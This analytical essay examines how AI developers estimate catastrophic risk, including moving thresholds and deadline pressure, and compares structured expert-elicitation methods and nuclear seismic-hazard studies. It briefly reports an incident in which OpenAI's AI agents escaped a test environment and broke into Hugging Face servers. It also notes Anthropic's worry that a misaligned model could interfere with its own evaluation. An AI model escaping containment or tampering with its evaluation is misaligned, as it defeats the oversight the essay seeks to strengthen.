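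The higher rating brought Anthropic unwelcome headlines. But the incidents were already public when the report came out on August 14, so "very low" would have been hard to defend. A company shows more candour when it raises a rating before outsiders know of any reason to. The change also seems to have required little of Anthropic. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly and that staff were using both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it described the model as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release.

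A less prominent disclosure in the same report is better evidence of candour. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters did not run on a large body of conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. In February, during that period, Anthropic listed the filters among its protections and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The assessment therefore relied partly on a safeguard with a large gap. An input can be wrong in this way without anyone tuning it, and outsiders learned of the error because Anthropic reported it.

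### Thresholds that move as models approach them

A developer can also keep its estimate and change the threshold. In one of Anthropic's biological tests, experts used a model to help write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical errors the protocol contained. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. By the time it published the results for Opus 4.6, it had lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model has to be considerably better to set off the warning. Anthropic said that further analysis and talks with experts had shown that the new figure better represented the obstacles people would meet in practice.

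The change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 errors. But the average had fallen from 8.4 for users of Claude Opus 4 to 5.6 for users of Opus 4.5, which was closer to the old limit. Anthropic gave the three groups different amounts of time, so the trend is uncertain. As with JPMorgan's new model for trading risk, the timing of the change is a reason to look closely at its justification.

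The threshold for automated research has changed more than once. In the system card, it was the work of one entry-level researcher. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic compared its models with a description from its recommendations for the whole industry, which refers to the work of "large, top-tier teams". By August the policy used a doubling of the rate of progress from before AI assistance, as quoted in *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026). Replacing a whole team is harder than replacing a junior employee, but the February description also covers AI that dramatically accelerates a team's work without replacing it, a possibility METR had found missing from Anthropic's argument. The February threshold is therefore harder to meet in one respect and easier in another, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

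Mowshowitz is not very worried about the August wording for automated research, but he is worried about the wording for new biological weapons, which now covers only whether AI can substitute for scarce human experts. He expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has technically crossed. He also expects developers to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. He accepts that new evidence can justify a more lenient rule, but he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a decision that depends on it is pending, because people are most likely to rationalise then.

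### Deadlines and competitors

The clearest evidence of time pressure comes from Anthropic, which disclosed in the system card for Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It warned that teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Anthropic's main worry was that a misaligned model could interfere with its own evaluation, though it considered this unlikely for Opus 4.6. But a rushed team is also more likely to let a convenient error through, as JPMorgan's reviewers did.

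Competition can affect the threshold as well as the estimate. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic faces a subtler pressure. In its cost-benefit argument, it counts staying in a position to do useful things, such as informing the world about AI, as a benefit to society. An employee who sincerely believes the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier can therefore want a low risk estimate for unselfish reasons.

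In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model, despite competition, because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. In February, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" where it was difficult to cleanly rule out that the model had reached the research threshold. It still released the model and published an additional risk analysis. The two risks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI is more cautious. But how a developer responds to unclear evidence affects its staff's incentives. Staff who want to release a model have more reason to produce a confident low estimate if doubt would delay the release.

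### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

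The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

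The public record isn't enough to tell who is right. An employee doing useful safety work can still break a rule that protects a company's legitimate secrets. OpenAI had let METR investigate an embarrassing failure, and METR published a detailed report on it in late August. There is no evidence that the dismissals changed a risk estimate.

They could still affect later estimates, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. METR could judge Anthropic's survey only because people at Anthropic sent it the questions and described the follow-ups. If employees at any developer believe that a misjudged message to an evaluator could get them fired, some will send evaluators less information, and they will probably be most careful with information that makes their employer look bad.

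## Structured group elicitation

In structured elicitation, the organisers write down a procedure in advance and put every expert through the same steps. One purpose is to prevent selective follow-up. In Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees, for example, the company went back to only the five who had given worrying answers. In the three widely used versions, Delphi, IDEA and SHELF, experts first estimate alone, then learn what the others think, and then can revise their estimates.

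### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, developed Delphi in the 1950s. The experts in a Delphi study don't have to meet. An organiser sends them all the same questions, collects their answers and reasons, and returns a summary that doesn't identify anyone. The experts then answer again. After a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers stop changing, the organiser reports the final answers, usually as a mean or median.

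In an early trial that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. The highest answer was a hundred times the lowest in the first round, but only about twice the lowest in the last. Nobody could check whether the correct number fell within the narrower range.

Delphi has a fairly good record on questions whose answers researchers can check. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. But in many of those studies, the participants were students answering general knowledge questions, and they had no reason to want a particular answer.

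The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for EU lawmakers, included Delphi in its 2014 guidance on expert judgement, together with SHELF and a method that weights experts by their answers to test questions. *Review of SEE guidelines* lists the Authority's version of Delphi as a separate protocol, in which experts give probability distributions and the organisers average those from the final round without asking for agreement. The guidance also divides the work among three groups: one frames the problem, a second chooses the method and the experts, and a third questions the experts. This makes it harder for someone who needs a particular result to both pick the experts and run the session.

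### IDEA, with one input worked through

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") grew out of Australian government requests for better decisions about pests and diseases. SaferAI's panel used it for the ransom scenario. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends 10 to 20 experts but reports that accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12.

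The experts first research the questions and answer them privately. For a quantity, they give the same four numbers as SaferAI's panel did: two limits, a best guess and a confidence level. The limits come first so that experts consider extreme cases before choosing a best guess. For the probability of a single event, the organisers drop the confidence level because people struggle to say how confident they are in their own probability.

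For the last step of the ransom example, disabling the backups, the organisers might ask, "Of 100 criminals who have used the AI model to get into a business's network, take control of its main machines and lock its data, how many will also disable the backups?" Five hypothetical experts answer under code names.

Their ranges are not yet comparable, because one expert may be 50 percent confident and another 100 percent. The organisers therefore stretch or shrink each range to the same level, usually 80 percent. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U and confidence C (in percent), the new limits are:

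lower limit = B − (B − L) × 80 / C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × 80 / C

| Expert | Lowest, highest, best guess | Confidence | Range at 80% | Second best guess | Second range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 30, 60, 45 | 60% | 25 to 65 | 45 | 25 to 65 |
| Birch | 40, 65, 50 | 80% | 40 to 65 | 50 | 40 to 65 |
| Quartz | 20, 35, 25 | 50% | 17 to 41 | 25 | 17 to 41 |
| Otter | 45, 75, 65 | 100% | 49 to 73 | 60 | 45 to 70 |
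| Maple | 2, 10, 5 | 80% | 2 to 10 | 50 | 30 to 65 |
| Average | Best guess 38 | | 27 to 51 | 46 | 31 to 61 |

The experts see a chart of all five answers and discuss it. A facilitator asks what could make the number very high or very low. Maple realises that the question was about criminals who had already locked the data, not everyone who attempts an attack. Otter decides to lower the estimate a little after hearing that many small firms now keep a copy of their data offline. The other three keep their numbers. All five then answer again in private, without having to agree, and the organisers average the results.

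If the other three steps still work half the time, the first average of 0.38 gives an expected harm of 95 million dollars, and the second average of 0.46 gives 115 million. The threshold is 100 million, so the model would have been cleared for release because one question was misread.

The guide describes a similar real case, in which a group estimated how many coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per survey run on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts estimated 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that the average was 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The Australian Institute of Marine Science treats 0.22 as the start of an outbreak, so the revised average, though much closer, was still on the wrong side of the threshold most important for a decision.

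That question came from a larger test, which Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) describe in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked participants 14 questions about the reef, all of which monitoring data would answer within months. Seventy-six people in eight groups took part in the first round. Fifty-eight stayed for the second, and 45 of them changed at least one estimate. The group averages almost always beat individual participants' estimates, and discussion improved both. Participants' backgrounds had no clear link to their performance.

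The trial is good evidence that IDEA catches misunderstandings and cancels out some individual error. But no decision depended on the answers, so the trial provides little evidence of how the method performs when experts want a particular result.

### SHELF

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts agree on a single probability curve instead of having their separate judgements averaged. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. The experts train on a practice question, then declare their expertise, their evidence and any interest they have in the outcome. Each privately gives a minimum, a maximum, and the median and quartiles that divide the range into four equally likely parts. A facilitator shows the group the resulting curves, leads a discussion and helps the group agree on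 one curve. The facilitator then explains what that curve implies, and the group adjusts it if the implications look wrong.

Experts who disagree strongly may never share a belief, so SHELF asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. In the backup example, Quartz could still believe that only 25 criminals in 100 would succeed, yet accept that the observer would say 45. An expert can make this concession without losing face. The question also resembles the "consider the opposite" exercise, because it asks people to set aside what they would like to be true. But the experts have to imagine the observer themselves, and an expert who wants a low number can imagine an observer who was persuaded by the arguments for one.

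Williams and colleagues tested SHELF while planning a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered ten questions with known answers, first alone and later as a group. The SHELF answers scored better than a plain average of the individual ones on all three measures of accuracy, and better than performance weighting on two of them. The test was very small, and it favoured SHELF because the specialists had already tried each question and seen one another's results before answering as a group. The group's ranges were also narrower, which Williams and colleagues note could mean either better knowledge or overconfidence.

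Two of the three specialists had helped write the grant application for the trial, which gave them a conflict of interest. The experiment did not measure the effect of this conflict, because the ten scored questions concerned existing ways of diagnosing the disease, where they had little reason to prefer one answer. The trial needed numbers about the new test, and nobody could score those.

### Twelve experts on fine particles

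A structured elicitation can end without agreement among the experts. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency published interviews with twelve experts on fine particles, the tiny specks of soot and chemicals in air pollution from traffic and power stations. It asked them how much the yearly death rate among American adults would fall if long-term exposure fell by one microgram per cubic metre of air. The answer mattered a great deal because avoided deaths made up as much as 90 percent of the dollar benefits the agency claimed for its air pollution rules.

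The experts' median estimates ran from about 0.7 percent to 1.6 percent. In a population with a million deaths a year, that is the difference between 7,000 and 16,000 lives. Ten of the twelve put the probability that fine particles cause the deaths at 90 percent or more, while the other two said 70 and 35 percent. A single agreed curve would have hidden most of this variation. The agency showed the twelve sets of answers separately, so readers could see how widely the experts agreed on the cause and how much a rule's estimated benefits depended on which expert they believed.

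The panel also shows how hard it is to find experts with nothing at stake. Several of the twelve had led studies they were assessing, so they knew the evidence especially well, but their reputations were tied to it.

### Which pressures each step limits

| Step | Pressure it limits | What a motivated expert can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private first answer | Deference to a boss or a confident speaker | Agree on a number with allies beforehand |
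| Written reasons | Bare assertion | Find a respectable reason for a number chosen for its effect |
| The same feedback for everyone | Selective checking of unwelcome answers | Argue against only the answers that hurt |
| Anonymity | Reprisal by employers, funders or colleagues | Give a slanted number without having to answer for it |
| Private last answer, then an average | Pressure to give in at the end | Shade every number slightly |
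| Declaring interests | Conflicts that the organisers don't know about | Declare the interest and give the same number |

The protocols are better at protecting honest experts from pressure than at stopping dishonest ones from skewing the estimates. An employee who fears looking disloyal can give a high estimate under a code name. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* describes an IDEA exercise that kept scores anonymous in both rounds to stop peer pressure from distorting individual judgements. SHELF gives less protection because the experts argue face to face.

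Anonymity also depends on the organiser keeping the list of code names secret. If a company runs its own panel, the organiser works for the same management as the experts, and in a group of sixteen colleagues a distinctive argument may reveal who wrote it. After the dismissals at OpenAI, a cautious employee might not trust an internal promise of anonymity. An outside organiser would offer better protection.

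Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking an estimate against the expert's employer, earlier statements or record. One compromise, used in the fine-particle study, is to publish the list of experts and, separately, their individual answers under code letters. Readers can then see who took part and how widely the answers varied, but they can't match answers to experts.

Averaging limits how far one person can move a result, but one expert in five can still change the decision by shading several estimates. Suppose that Quartz works for the developer and answered 25 while privately thinking that 45 of the 100 criminals would succeed. An honest answer would have raised the final average from 46 to 50 and the expected harm from 115 to 125 million dollars. Now suppose that Quartz lowers the estimates for all four steps by the same 20 points, and that the honest average for each step is 0.5.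 Each average drops to 0.46, and the expected harm falls from 125 million dollars to about 90 million, which is below the threshold. The facilitator would notice only that Quartz is pessimistic about the criminals' chances.

Using the median would stop this particular manoeuvre, since the median for the backups is 50 whichever number Quartz gives. It would also ignore an honest expert who knew something the others did not. *Aggregating predictions from experts*, a review by McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), found no agreement on the best way to combine estimates.

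### What the protocols leave open

A recent study of AI risk shows how many choices organizers make before experts give any estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study that a team based mainly at MIT ran between September and November 2025. In three rounds, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and once assuming "pragmatic" precautions. Under the first assumption, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5 percent, for dangerous capabilities, compared with 12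 percent for the same risk with precautions.

*Who is invited.* The team could track invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. Others came through open self-nomination and professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers, and that experts who rate only their own field may be especially worried about it. Among those who gave an employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at leading AI companies. None of this is improper, but a team that recruited mostly from AI companies could have followed the same protocol equally well and might have obtained much lower numbers. The problem is worse if background doesn't predict accuracy, as the reef trial suggests, because an organiser can then defend almost any list of experts.

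The survey's definition of "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths or a loss of more than 100 billion dollars. Spread over five years, that loss is 20 billion dollars a year, and one panellist argued that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. Two experts with identical beliefs will therefore disagree about whether the harm is catastrophic if one adds up losses from scams and the other pictures a single disaster. The team raised the threshold from 10 billion dollars to 100 billion after trying the survey on six people. The change was sensible, but it was a policy choice that affects the headline result. Forecasting tournaments that asked about a far worse event, 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Because both the question and the kind of expert differed, we can't tell from the gap which panel overestimated the risk.

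Organisers can let the experts challenge the wording of the questions before anyone estimates. In the IDEA exercise behind *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts' comments on the draft species groups led to many revisions. On an AI panel with people from both sides, this would let each side object to a slanted question.

A facilitator who wants a lower average can get one by questioning only the high estimates, without asking anyone to change a number. The danger is greatest in SHELF, where the facilitator also helps to decide when the group has agreed. Delphi organisers can influence experts through the summary they send back. The MIT team used language models to help summarise experts' comments, but it also showed the experts the raw comments, so a slanted summary would have been easy to spot. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the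 study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

Whoever writes the summary for the public also chooses how to present the percentages. In the paper, they describe what experts believe, and a footnote warns against reading them as calibrated real-world frequencies. The first heading on MIT's website *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The next sentence attributes the figure to experts, but many readers will remember only the heading.

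*An interest the whole panel shares.* Discussion and averaging cancel errors that point in different directions, but if all the panellists lean the same way, the average does too, and nobody has a reason to object. Employees who own shares in an AI developer might all prefer a low estimate, while researchers whose field exists because people fear AI might all prefer a high one. Most of MIT's panellists specialise in AI risk, which could have raised their estimates, though the study contains no evidence that it did. A shared interest can also be hard to tell from shared knowledge, since people who have studied a danger for years may be worried because they understand it. Recruiting people with opposing interests helps if both sides are willing to take part.

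### Learning or conformity?

Experts whose estimates converge between rounds may have learned from one another or merely followed the majority. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, and much less often when they could write their answers privately. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found in 1955 that conformity also fell, but did not disappear, when people answered anonymously from separate booths. They distinguished conforming to gain approval, which anonymity should reduce, from conforming because other people's answers seem informative, which anonymity does not prevent.

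Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed in 2011 how this second kind of influence can mislead. They asked 144 students the same factual questions several times. Students who saw the others' estimates gave increasingly similar answers and grew more confident, but their average did not get substantially closer to the truth. A risk analyst who saw only the narrower range would have mistaken the agreement for improved accuracy.

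The students exchanged only numbers, whereas the experts in Delphi and IDEA also see arguments. That difference probably matters. In the starfish case, the estimate improved because people could explain and correct their answers. Hemming and colleagues also cite evidence that adding discussion to a standard Delphi makes answers more accurate.

Comments from MIT's panel suggest that some experts learned from each other. One gave deployers, the organisations that put AI into products, the highest level of responsibility for polluted information, explaining that other experts' input had clarified where the harm arises. Others kept their ratings. One compared blaming regulators for AI risks to blaming judges for crimes, and another wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". In the later rounds, each expert's earlier answers were already filled in, which made them easy to keep.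 But the team selected these comments as clear examples, so we can't tell from them how many experts changed their ratings for a good reason.

The panel's members often agreed about who was extremely vulnerable to a risk, but they still differed sharply on the most important question, how likely catastrophe was. A panel can also appear to converge because dissenters leave, and 58 of this panel's 272 experts did not complete all three rounds.

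Checking the MIT forecasts against outcomes would help show whether the experts converged through conformity, but the forecasts run to September 2030. Organisers could test for conformity sooner by randomly dividing a panel into three groups before the second round. One group would see only the other experts' numbers, one only their reasons, and one neither. If the experts who saw only numbers changed their estimates as much as those who saw only reasons, most of the convergence would probably be conformity. On a panel where most members work for the developer, conformity would pull the few outsiders towards the company's view and make the final range too narrow.

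## Separating evaluators from advocates in nuclear hazard studies

In the late 1980s, two organisations estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear power plants in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked for the utilities. Large earthquakes are rare there, so both relied heavily on expert judgement. They published very different results for the same sites.

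In 1990 the NRC ran both sets of results through the same models of two plants for NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents. For Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the mean frequency of core damage from earthquakes was about one in 13,000 per year with Livermore's estimates and one in 320,000 with EPRI's, a 25-fold difference. For Surry in Virginia, the means differed about fivefold. The medians differed less, by factors of about 6 for Peach Bottom and 2.5 for Surry.

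EPRI, the utilities' institute, produced the lower numbers, but the gap can be explained without a motive. Some of the same experts took part in both studies, and their inputs largely overlapped. The studies differed mainly in how they handled uncertainty. Livermore questioned its experts individually, and one of its five ground-motion specialists chose a model that predicted far stronger shaking than the others did. As in the ransom model, one outlier can raise the mean a great deal while barely moving the median. EPRI's experts worked in six teams with a shared database and discussed their interpretations at workshops, and EPRI used a narrower set of ground-motion models. When Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, its means fell towards EPRI's.

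NUREG-1150 had already made expert judgement more formal. To estimate its uncertain inputs, the team trained experts in probability, let them research the questions and hear each other's evidence, and then interviewed each one alone. Readers could trace every number to a written reason. But each expert still gave a personal opinion, and nobody had the job of weighing the rival opinions fairly.

### The committee's procedure

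The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI then paid for a committee of seven to resolve the disagreement. The committee concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) that hazard studies differed because of their procedures rather than their science. If so, anyone who can choose the procedure after seeing the results can greatly influence the answer.

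The SSHAC procedure, named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, divides the work usually expected of an expert into separate roles.

| Role | Task | In the ransom example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents data without arguing for a conclusion | An insurance analyst shows how often victims recovered their data from backups |
| Proponent | Argues for one model and answers challenges | A researcher argues that AI makes backups much easier to disable |
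| Evaluator | Weighs all the data and models, including rivals to their own | Security specialists decide how credible each argument is |
| Integrator | Combines the evaluations into one model and answers for it | An analyst builds the final distribution and defends it |
| Peer reviewer | Watches the process and objects while there is time to fix it | An outsider points out that nobody considered cloud backups |

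One person can hold several roles but must say which one they are speaking in. An employee of an AI developer could argue openly for a low number as a proponent, because someone else would decide how much weight the argument deserves.

The NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2117, 2012) sets out three workshops. The first covers the important issues and available data, the second covers alternative interpretations, and the third gives evaluators feedback on their draft models. Between workshops, evaluators build a logic tree, in which each branch is a possible model or value with a weight. In an AI risk study, an evaluator might give a weight of 0.3 to a model in which AI barely helps attackers and 0.7 to one in which it helps a lot.

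The finished tree should represent the "centre, body and range" of the reasonable views, meaning their middle, overall shape and extremes. In 1997 the committee described these as the views of the "informed technical community", or what experts in general would think if they had gone through the whole process. Many people took this to mean a poll of experts. The 2012 guidelines therefore refer to "technically defensible interpretations", so an evaluator can leave out a popular model if the evidence is against it, but has to explain why.

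Hazard studies can be done at four levels, which rise in complexity and cost, according to the NRC's later guidance, NUREG-2213. At Level 1, an integrator works mainly from published research. At Level 2, the integrator also talks to resource experts and proponents. At Level 3, everyone meets in workshops, and a team of evaluators builds one model together. At Level 4, several evaluators or teams build separate models, and a "technical facilitator/integrator" runs the process and combines the models. On this scale, an AI developer whose own staff read the test results and write a risk report is working at about Level 1 or 2.

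At the two highest levels, a panel of peer reviewers follows the project from the start. Budnitz and colleagues called waiting for the final report a gamble, because a serious problem found then may mean redoing much of the work. By that standard, METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports came late, after the models were in use.

### PEGASOS and the operators' objections

The procedure's hardest test was in Switzerland, where the nuclear regulator, now called ENSI, told the operators of the country's four nuclear sites in 1999 to commission a Level 4 study. The operators paid for the study, PEGASOS, which ran from 2000 to 2004 and used 21 experts: four teams of three studied where earthquakes start, five people studied how shaking travels through rock, and four studied how the soil under each plant changes the shaking. Renault (2014), in *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment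 of nuclear power plants*, counts 13 workshops and 17 elicitation meetings.

PEGASOS put the hazard well above earlier Swiss estimates. ENSI (2016) later recalled, in an order to the Gösgen plant, that the regulator thought the study had advanced the state of the art in some respects, but that its range of uncertainty was rather wide and further research could narrow it.

The width of the range mattered to the operators. Klügel (2005), in *Case Studies in Switzerland*, gave figures from earlier risk studies of Gösgen, where he worked as a risk analyst. A less uncertain estimate of the hazard cut the calculated mean frequency of core damage from earthquakes from about 14 in a million per year to 5.5 in a million, although the median stayed at about 1.4 in a million. Strengthening 58 masonry walls then cut the mean to 1.8 in a million, which was only a slightly larger reduction in proportion.

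Klügel, who became the best-known critic of PEGASOS, argued in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (Klügel, 2005) that the SSHAC procedure lets uncertainties accumulate without limit and so exaggerates the hazard in regions with few earthquakes. He also objected to the use of American formulas for how shaking weakens with distance, and reported that the results had failed all of the plant's benchmark tests. In *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*, Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005) replied that these tests validated nothing because they were just other hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions, that gave different answers.

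Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Klügel's employer faced the cost of a higher hazard estimate, and Musson's co-authors included people who had worked on PEGASOS. The reply is persuasive about the tests, since a second set of judgements can't show that the first is wrong. But Klügel's complaint about accumulated uncertainty was partly right. The regulator also thought the range might be too wide, mainly because separate groups had assessed the rock and the soil and could have counted some of the same uncertainty twice.

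### What the operators redid

In 2008 the operators began the PEGASOS Refinement Project, which their association, swissnuclear, funded and managed. Its stated aim was to reduce the uncertainty. The ground-motion experts built an entirely new logic tree, and the plants drilled boreholes and measured their soils. Not all of the measurements helped the operators. Renault, who worked for swissnuclear, reports that different techniques led to significantly different models of the soil. The overall uncertainty about soil still fell, partly because the project stopped counting some of it twice.

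The project largely left alone the part about where and how often earthquakes start. In its review of PEGASOS, the regulator had listed nine possible improvements, and six concerned this part or its links with the others. But the experts on earthquake sources had concluded in 2006 that more work there would not reduce the uncertainty much. The regulator accepted the limited plan, on the understanding that the project would check whether changes to this part really had little effect.

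The Swiss Seismological Service, a public body, had issued a new catalogue of past earthquakes. It used a new way of converting older measurements to a common scale, which lowered the magnitudes of the larger earthquakes by 0.1. When the source teams recalculated their inputs, the strength of shaking expected once in 10,000 years at the Beznau plant fell by 22, 42, 12 or 12 percent, depending on the team. The estimated average interval between magnitude 6.5 earthquakes within 50 kilometres of Gösgen rose from about 3,500 years in PEGASOS to about 9,000 years.

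The regulator's reviewers asked in 2009 and again in 2011 for a new elicitation of the source experts, and the project's managers refused both times. The source teams finished in 2011 but, according to ENSI (2015), first saw what their choices implied for the overall earthquake rate at a meeting in May 2013, when they could no longer change anything. ENSI thought the new rates were too low. An earthquake of about magnitude 6.6 had struck Basel in 1356, and trenches across a nearby fault showed five large earthquakes in roughly the past 12,000 years.

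ENSI therefore rejected the project's final results. It accepted the work on ground motion and soil, and praised much of it.

The project's technical leaders disagreed strongly. In *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*, Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015) listed meetings from 2008 onwards at which the source teams had discussed the new catalogue, and described many calculations the teams had requested. They argued that the teams had considered the evidence from the trenches and found it too uncertain to settle the matter. They also accused the reviewers of exceeding their role. Under the 2012 guidelines, reviewers judge whether the experts have justified their models and weights, and don't propose their own. ENSI relied on the 1997 version, in which the experts are supposed to represent the wider community. It treated the large differences between the four teams as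 a sign that the teams hadn't talked enough.

The two sides were therefore applying different versions of the same procedure. ENSI's best argument applies whichever version is right. Evaluators can't properly endorse a model if they haven't seen its main implication, and the experts on the original PEGASOS saw the same kind of plot in 2003. The project's many meetings show that the teams knew the catalogue mattered, but the meetings didn't replace showing them that plot.

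ENSI then created a hybrid by combining the project's models of ground motion and soil with the Swiss Seismological Service's own model of earthquake sources. The hybrid gave a higher hazard estimate than either the project's model or the Service's, according to ENSI's *PEGASOS* page. This can happen if each original model pairs one high component with one low one. If the hazard were the product of two factors, and one model had factors of 1 and 2 and the other 2 and 1, both would give 2, but a hybrid with the two higher factors would give 4. In May 2016, about 17 years after the regulator first asked for a new study, ENSI ordered the operators to use the hybrid and redo their safety analyses by dates between 2018 and 2020.

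### Correction or pressure?

It was both, in different parts of the project. The work on ground motion and soil was mostly correction. The regulator had independently called for less uncertainty, the operators paid for new measurements that could have come out either way, and the regulator accepted the results.

The decision to refine the study at all is harder to defend under the counterfactual test. The operators probably would not have spent years and a great deal of money narrowing the range if PEGASOS had found a low hazard. They also chose which parts to reopen, and their choice didn't match the regulator's list.

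The operators didn't plan the fall in the source part, though it looks at first like the clearest case of pressure. It came from a public agency's catalogue, which they had expected to matter little. The managers' later decision was suspicious, because they declined to reopen the elicitation after the change turned out to be large and welcome. They had an ordinary reason, since the project was already running late. They probably wouldn't have stuck to the schedule if the new catalogue had raised the hazard by 22 percent, but nobody can check this.

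Critics of nuclear power saw more pressure than this. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, ENSI ordered the plants to recheck their earthquake safety, and swissnuclear calculated interim figures from the unfinished project. energisch.ch (2013) complained that the figures for the Mühleberg plant were about 40 percent lower than the original PEGASOS values, and that industry assumptions had replaced many of the international experts' models. The site campaigns against nuclear power, and the industry had little choice but to use unfinished work when the regulator wanted figures within weeks. Still, the operators were able to use the lower figures years before the review of them was finished.

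No evidence has emerged that any of the scientists biased an estimate in the operators' favor. Even Klügel, who kept questioning how useful the results were, wrote in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* (2016) that the scientists had worked "completely independent from sponsors". The pressure seems to have affected the managers' decisions about what to study and when to stop, and a rule about the experts' roles doesn't cover those decisions.

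The experts found it hard to keep the roles of evaluator and advocate apart. ENSI saw no recognisable evaluation phase in the ground-motion work until about 2011, three years in, and even then the experts struggled to stop arguing for their own models. They were academics and consultants with no power plant to defend, but scientists can have as much at stake in their own theories as in a salary.

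### Who could evaluate AI risk?

When Anthropic surveyed sixteen employees, it used them as evaluators of their own employer's product. They knew the model better than anyone, so they would have made excellent resource experts. Under the SSHAC procedure, they would have described what the model could and couldn't do, and other people would have estimated the probability.

Impartial evaluators for AI risk models are hard to find. Researchers who have spent years warning about AI have a position to defend, as do academics who have called the warnings hype. Staff at a rival developer might gain from a delay. Government testing institutes are better placed, although their governments may want a domestic company to succeed. The most promising evaluators may be people in neighbouring fields who respond to cyberattacks, study epidemics or analyse the risks of chemical plants. They know how attacks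 and accidents unfold, and few of them have much to gain from the release or delay of a particular AI model. They would have to learn about AI from the resource experts and proponents at the workshops, which are held for that purpose.

Touzet and colleagues outline another arrangement in which developers build the risk model, independent experts audit it and regulators compare the result with a threshold. This is cheaper, but it gives the developer the integrator's job. In a stricter version, the developer would supply the data and outsiders would set the weights.

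Good evaluators are scarce. When two ground-motion experts left the Swiss project halfway through, the managers replaced them with one person, apparently because so few qualified people could have caught up. A full study also takes a lot of everyone's time. If 21 experts each spent 40 days a year on an AI study for four years, at 1,500 dollars a day, their fees alone would total about 5 million dollars. A leading AI developer could easily afford this, but a small company or university group could not.

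The delay is a bigger problem than the cost. Faults near Basel will behave much the same in ten years, so a study that takes four years is still useful when it ends. But Anthropic's misalignment ratings covered several generations of models in ten months, so a Level 4 study of one AI model would finish long after the company had replaced it.

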